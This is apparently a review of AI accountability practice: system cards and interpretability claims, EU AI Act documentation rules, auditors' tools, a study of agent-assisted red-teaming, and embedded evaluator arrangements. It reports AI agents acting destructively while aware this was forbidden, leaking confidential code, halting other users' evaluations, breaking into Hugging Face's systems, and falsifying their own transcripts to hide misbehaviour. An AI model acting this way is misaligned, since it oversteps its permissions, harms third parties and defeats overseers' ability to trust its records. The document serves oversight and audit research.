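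One of the experts, a senior researcher on language models, argued strongly for keeping a standard format. The researcher thought that interaction makes a card more subjective, and wanted the interactive part to look different from the rest. This objection is serious for audits, because two auditors who each type in ten sentences will see different results, and either could be misled. If the model gets nine of ten sentences right, its true accuracy on such sentences could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. With a fixed table, both auditors see the same figures, and a regulator can compare them with another model's.

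However, a fixed table covers only the questions the developer thought of. The experts expected interaction to help people ask their own questions, and one analyst liked not having to trust the developer's reported results. The prototype largely avoids the conflict by keeping a stable overview on one side and the reader's own tests on the other. For an audit, it would also need to save those tests so that a second auditor could repeat them.

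### One interpretability claim in a system card

The long system cards of 2026 include findings about models' internal activity, which readers are even less able to check than a table of results. One example is in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. Anthropic reports in the summary that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while carrying them out.

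The claim matters to an overseer because it affects the remedy. If a model deletes files because it does not represent them as off limits, clearer instructions may solve the problem. If it represents the deletion as forbidden and goes ahead anyway, an operator would do better to remove its permission to delete files.

Anthropic had made a similar claim about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of that model's card, shows the kind of evidence that can support such a claim. It describes several incidents, including one in which the model published confidential code against the user's wishes and another in which the user asked it to stop one evaluation and it stopped all users' evaluations. During these incidents, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active inside the model.

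To infer awareness from active features, one has to establish that the features are active at the right moments, that their labels describe what they respond to, and that the activity concerns the model's own action. The last is the hardest to establish. In the earlier example of the forbidden macro, the model wrote a variable called `No_macro_used` into its script. A feature for concealment might become active because that name looks like a cover-up to any reader, including a model processing its own text. Activity before the model wrote the name would be more convincing.

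An auditor who wanted to test the claim would need different evidence, and often different access, for each part of it:

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would test it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes reckless actions | Transcripts of many similar tasks | Anyone who can query the model, given enough runs |
| The features were active at the time | Activations from the same transcripts | The developer, or an auditor with white-box access |
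| The labels are accurate | A random sample of other texts that activate the features | Any reader, if the developer publishes the sample |
| The features mean something unusual | How often they are active during harmless work | Any reader, if the developer publishes the rate |
| The features affect what the model does | The model's behaviour when researchers suppress them | The developer, or an auditor with white-box access |

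With black-box access, she could check only the first part without the developer's help. Anthropic could supply some of the rest with little extra work. According to *Section 4b* of the same summary, the company used an automated system to sample transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview and monitor features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It was therefore well placed to work out how often those features are active when nothing is wrong.

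Outside testing does not automatically cover claims about what goes on inside a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the organisations that tested the model before release. The summary of the system card cites outside testing to support its judgement that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, but readers should not take that as support for claims about the model's internals.

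Readers who rely on a summary also need it to match the rest of the document. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 card, which had described the model's alignment risk as "low" when the relevant section rated it "very low". In September, Anthropic described the risk for Opus 5.5 as "low". If the words mean the same in both cards, the rated risk went up between the two models, but someone who had read only the uncorrected summary would have seen no change. Anthropic listed the correction at the front of the document, which helps people who return to it but not those who had already copied the rating into a report.

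### Making interpretability findings reviewable

Specialists in interpretability have trouble checking one another's results too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Someone deciding whether to use a model in a hospital could not have known which of the first two to believe.

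Small choices can change a finding considerably. A common method, activation patching, tests whether a component of a model contributes to a behaviour. Researchers run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that removes the behaviour. They then repeat the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the normal run, and calculate:

**effect of the component = score with the copied activation − score on the corrupted prompt**

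Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum cuts the probability of "Paris" to 2%. If copying one component's activation from the original run into the altered run raises it to 60%, the effect is 58 percentage points, and that component seems to carry information about the tower. A different replacement for the tower might give another result, and measuring the model's raw scores instead of probabilities can change which components look most important. Lan and colleagues add that a large effect from each component does not prove that the behaviour needs all of them.

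The paper lists common mistakes with a check for each. Researchers who show only favourable examples should also test random ones and report failures. They should run their method on a model with scrambled weights. If it still finds convincing explanations, it is not measuring anything real. If they have only a correlation between a feature and a behaviour, they should intervene on the feature. These checks would apply to the claim about Mythos 5.

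Lan and colleagues want three things to support such checks. The first is an online platform where people can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't amount to a paper, and where authors can revise their claims at any time. The second is a set of shared guidelines, which experts would write from the most useful criticisms. The third is a system that links each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. In a system card, such links might have exposed the mismatch between "low" and "very low", since the summary would have pointed to the rating it reported.

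The proposal is weaker for commercial models. Volunteers can repeat an experiment on an open model, but not on Claude, because Anthropic does not release the weights. They could still examine the reasoning and ask for missing controls, but someone with access to the model would have to run those controls. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be of little use unless many people took part, and that a finding could pass a checklist and still be wrong. They advise against relying on the guidelines until researchers have tested them in practice.

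### Cards for software, and cards that software writes

Software could read some of this documentation for people who cannot read it all. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want developers to publish more of each system card in machine-readable form. They propose giving each known safety hazard an identification number, modelled on the numbers that security staff use for flaws in ordinary software. An operator's software could then compare the list of hazards with the systems in use and alert the operator to any that apply.

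This would work well for a fault that a developer can describe once and then fix, such as a particular prompt that defeats a filter, but less well for a tendency. Gemma's mistake about the range of random numbers was common or rare depending on the parameter names, and a single entry marked "fixed" or "not fixed" could not record that. An operator would also need to know the test conditions, which are harder to standardise.

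Language models can put existing cards into a standard order. Toma and colleagues selected 48 long, detailed cards from Hugging Face and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rearrange them under Mitchell's headings. The median card lost 4.5% of its pieces of information, and 1.9% of all sections contained misplaced information. A standard order would make it easier to compare two models, as long as someone checks that no important warning was lost.

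Writing a new card is harder. When a language model wrote cards for the same 48 models from their papers and files, 26 of the cards (54%) were entirely correct, and most of the others had only one inaccurate section. Errors often came from speculation or from citing a source that did not support the statement. The generated text differed most from the original cards in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. These models were well documented, so results would probably be worse for an obscure model with no paper.

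A fluent card can also hide how little evidence is behind it. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' *MetaGAI* (2026), three language models drafted cards for 2,541 models and datasets from papers and online files. The drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, but Zhang and colleagues found that this mostly reflected a lack of evidence in the sources. They also found that language models that filled in more fields tended to be less faithful to the sources. An empty section is more useful to an auditor than a plausible paragraph about tests nobody ran, because she can see what to ask the developer.

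### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires several kinds of documentation, each intended for a different reader. Articles 11, 13 and 14 concern high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 53 concerns general-purpose models, including the large language models behind most chatbots.

| Provision | What the provider must supply | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
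| Article 11 | Up-to-date technical documentation showing that a high-risk system complies with the law | Authorities and the bodies that assess compliance |
| Article 13 | Instructions for use, with the system's abilities, limits and risks | Organisations that use the system |
| Article 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it | People who oversee the system |
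| Article 53 | Technical documentation on a general-purpose model, and information on its abilities and limits | Authorities on request, and companies that build the model into their own products |

Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

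Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 53 of the EU AI Act. The code includes a Model Documentation Form. Because readers need different information, the form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Its standard format also makes omissions easy to spot. However, developers do not have to publish most of the information, so an independent auditor without a contract may never see it.

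Many of the developers whose cards have the largest gaps face the lightest legal requirements. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from Article 53's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Chae and colleagues note that the threshold in California's law on frontier AI is ten times higher. A small open-weight model can fall below both thresholds and still be used in thousands of products.

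Article 13 comes closest to requiring that people understand what they receive, since it requires instructions that are clear and comprehensible to the organisations using the system. Article 14 goes further in one respect by requiring a design that helps overseers remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on automated output. But none of Articles 11, 13, 14 and 53 requires a provider to test whether a sample of readers understands the material. Article 9 requires providers to test that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14. A strict regulator might read this as a duty to test the instructions on people, although the text does not mention such a test.

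Illinois SB 315 deals with annual audits. An audit can establish whether a developer's statements are true, which none of the studies of model cards tried to do. To find out whether operators can use those statements, the auditor would also have to ask some operators to predict what the system will do, with and without the document.

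## How auditors work in practice and what they ask for

Besides examining the model, an auditor has to decide what to look for, get the data and persuade someone to act on her findings.

### Tools that exist and tools that auditors lack

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditors. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and consultancies. The researchers also catalogued 390 audit tools, both software and written frameworks, and sorted them by the stage of the audit at which people use them.

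Auditors have many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for changes. Of 390 audit tools, only 45 (12%) help discover harms, for example by collecting reports of past incidents. Interviewees struggled to find suitable tools, obtain good data and apply consistent standards, and they often adapted existing tools or built their own.

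Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 practitioners by Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. A regulator who receives audits of two similar systems may therefore be unable to compare them.

The catalogue ends in September 2023, before activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders existed. Most interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, all in North America and Europe. Interviews can show that auditors lack a tool without showing that the tool would help them.

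### Help with exploring and help with judging

AI agents could help auditors discover harms by suggesting what to test. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* tested this with Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, a system in which users audit a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers. The researchers designed the system over four months with three e-commerce practitioners.

One agent suggests messages that might make the chatbot fail, such as a question from someone whose mother cannot afford her medication and wants supplements to manage her blood sugar. The auditor can send the message, edit it or write her own. When she ends the conversation, a second agent, the Detector, reports the type and severity of any failure it finds. A third agent drafts the report. The auditor decides the final verdict and text.

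The participants were 71 students in one course at a US university, most of whom had never tried to make an AI system misbehave as part of a test. They audited the chatbot for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the agents first.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts by all auditors | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
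| Attack strategies each auditor tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories each auditor covered | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure each auditor covered | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts rated High or Critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled when auditors used the agents, but 35 of the 71 auditors had no success with or without the agents. Thirty did better with them and six did worse. Auditors using the agents also tried significantly more strategies and products, but not significantly more types of failure.

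The students had collectively tried every strategy without the agents' help. The agents instead widened the range of strategies each student tried, which would matter more to an auditor working alone than to a group of 71.

The higher success rate is harder to interpret because auditors decided for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded, and with the agents they also saw the Detector's opinion. Some of the increase may reflect more generous judging. The researchers suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved agents. The Detector and the chatbot also both ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared some blind spots.

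Students found the suggested messages most useful when they had no ideas of their own. Twenty-four said the suggestions led them to consider attacks they might not have thought of, while six said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. One student began writing messages in the agent's style.

Suggested messages succeeded 19.1% of the time. Messages that auditors wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when they had the agents and 4.4% when they did not. The auditors who had the agents may have learned from the suggestions, or the Detector may have led them to count more attempts as successes.

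When it came to judging, the students mostly accepted what the agents gave them:

- The Detector reported a failure in 275 of 310 attempts (89%).
- For those 275 attempts, the auditor recorded the same type of failure as the Detector 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time.
- Auditors submitted 150 of 160 draft reports (94%) without changing a word.

One student admitted that when using the agents, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Others complained that the Detector reported harmless behaviour, but its labels usually stayed in the record.

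Those labels do not match the auditors' count of successes. The auditors recorded the Detector's type of failure on 264 attempts but counted only 51 attempts as successful, so at least 213 attempts had a failure label but were not counted as successes. In some of these, the chatbot may have failed in a way the auditor was not aiming for, and in others the auditor may have kept a label she did not believe. Counting labels therefore gives about five times as many failures as counting successes.

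The researchers distinguish between giving people material to reason with and reasoning for them. An auditor who receives a suggested message must still decide whether to send it, read the reply and decide what to try next, which is close to active construction. If she receives a finished verdict or report, she only has to approve it, so she can easily slip into passive reading.

This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because everyone who had help had all three agents at once. High agreement does not prove over-reliance, since the Detector may often have been right. A better test would include failure reports that the researchers know are false and count how many the auditors accept. The students also had 12 minutes and no responsibility for the outcome, so they had less reason to edit a draft than a professional who has to sign it.

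To counter over-reliance, the auditor could record her own verdict before she sees the Detector's. This would at least preserve her independent opinion, though deciding first did not reduce over-reliance in Buçinca's 2025 experiment on choosing exercises.

### What the recipients of an audit ask for

The researchers then interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. Each spent about an hour trying the system and examining the students' audits on a dashboard that grouped the attempts by strategy, type of failure and product.

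The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered as well as what it had found. Ten failures in 12 attempts would be more alarming than ten in 1,000. One practitioner wanted success rates next to each category, to avoid opening rows one by one. Another asked who had done the testing and exactly what the label "safety" included.

The auditors disagreed about which findings to examine first. One began with the most common type of failure, and another put severity before frequency. A third would escalate privacy and fairness problems even if they were rare. A record that readers can sort would therefore have suited all of them, unlike a report with a single fixed ranking.

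They also wanted to repeat a successful attack after the developer had tried to fix the problem. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* concludes that an audit record should preserve:

- the goal of the attack, every message and the relevant context
- the reasons for judging the result a failure
- which parts an agent wrote and what the auditor changed
- the versions of the system under test and of the auditing agents

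Replaying an attack once is often not enough to check whether the developer has fixed it, because language models can answer the same message differently. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single replay will fail 70% of the time even if nothing has been fixed. The chance that ten independent replays all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. An audit record should therefore include how often the attack worked, as well as how to repeat it.

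The practitioners also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." They asked when the developers had last updated the attack strategies and why an agent had suggested a particular message. One worried that suggestions would "converge upon averages" and miss unusual behaviour. If a company replaces the Detector between two audits, a fall in reported failures may mean only that the new Detector is less sensitive.

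The four interviewees all came from one industry, so they do not represent all recipients of audits. Their interviews help identify needs that a designer might overlook, such as being able to replay an attack. The interviews cannot show which form of record works better, because nobody made the same decision with two different forms.

### Six days with the records of an incident

Outside auditors seldom receive a developer's detailed records. For an ordinary evaluation in June, OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its full chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire, and its communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

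In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they received and what they could not establish.

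OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they concealed their actions, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI chose the period to investigate and asked for the question about the test.

The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August.

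| What they received | Form | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' communications | 1.2 million raw entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated in other places |
| Records of individual agents | About 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long | Most lacked a small part, and none gave the time of each action |
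| Explanations from staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Staff were still investigating the incident themselves |
| A model for analysing the data | GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free use | The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated |

The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. Transcripts selected this way can show how agents carried out an attack, but not how typical those agents were. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these.

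The investigators checked the new set by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same check whenever a developer selects the records, if they have a second record to compare them with.

The investigators had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase. On the third visit, they also learned from the wider data that it was usually an agent's name.

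Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they had AI agents analyse most of it. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages that were often hard to understand, and they did not highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later described such outputs as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

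The investigators checked what they could but had to rely heavily on the agents' conclusions, because a thousand pages of analysis was almost as hard to review as the original transcripts. The students auditing the shopping chatbot had also accepted most of what their agents produced, but they had only short conversations to check.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

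Agents had experimented with falsifying transcripts, changing small parts of at least 7% of them. The investigators found only obvious examples but could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out that other models had played a small part, or that agents had successfully altered the message records, though they thought such alteration unlikely.

The agreement excluded some larger questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were effective. METR's own proposal for incident investigations had included questions about training and wider patterns. A full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

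OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, which paraphrases some of the others. A statement at the front says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. This gives readers some idea of what is missing, but they have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

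The investigators accepted no compensation except free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators relied mainly on messages and transcripts, not readings of the models' internals. Interpretability tools might still have been useful, but the case cannot settle that, especially as the main model was unavailable. The selection of records, the time allowed and the quality of summaries can all limit an investigation, as this case shows. It cannot show which format would have worked best, because the investigators had also had more time by the point when they received the wider set of transcripts and understood more.

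The falsified transcripts are another problem because auditors normally treat transcripts as evidence. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up their misbehaviour.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic said these "embedded evaluators" would have access comparable to an employee's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. They could watch models in training and talk to staff. An auditor with that access could look for relevant records herself and depend less on what the developer chose to give her.

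The two companies also promised that evaluators would control their own findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. However, a trade secret can also be evidence of risk, so a promise to remove only confidential information does not settle the dispute.

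Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. METR's experience at OpenAI supports his concern. Wider access may make this worse unless evaluators also get more time or better ways to search.

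OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
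| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

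Of the four assessments, Goodfire's relies most directly on interpretability. Goodfire's researchers will use their findings to help OpenAI monitor training and correct faults. They also plan to publish some of what they learn, but an outside auditor may need different information from an engineer trying to repair a model.

The time allowed also varies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month pilot by a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. METR's team spent only six days on the Hugging Face incident.

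Apollo's agreement addresses some of the problems in that investigation. Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Critics say the arrangements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The assessors cannot read internal messages or choose whom to speak to as freely as employees can. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

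Evaluators depend on staff to explain records and point out what is missing, but staff may also be reluctant to speak freely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Former colleagues told one of the two that they were now afraid to speak.

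The pilots should show which records evaluators could obtain and which questions they could not answer. They are unlikely to show which form of delivery works best, because the four teams are examining different subjects and have different access.
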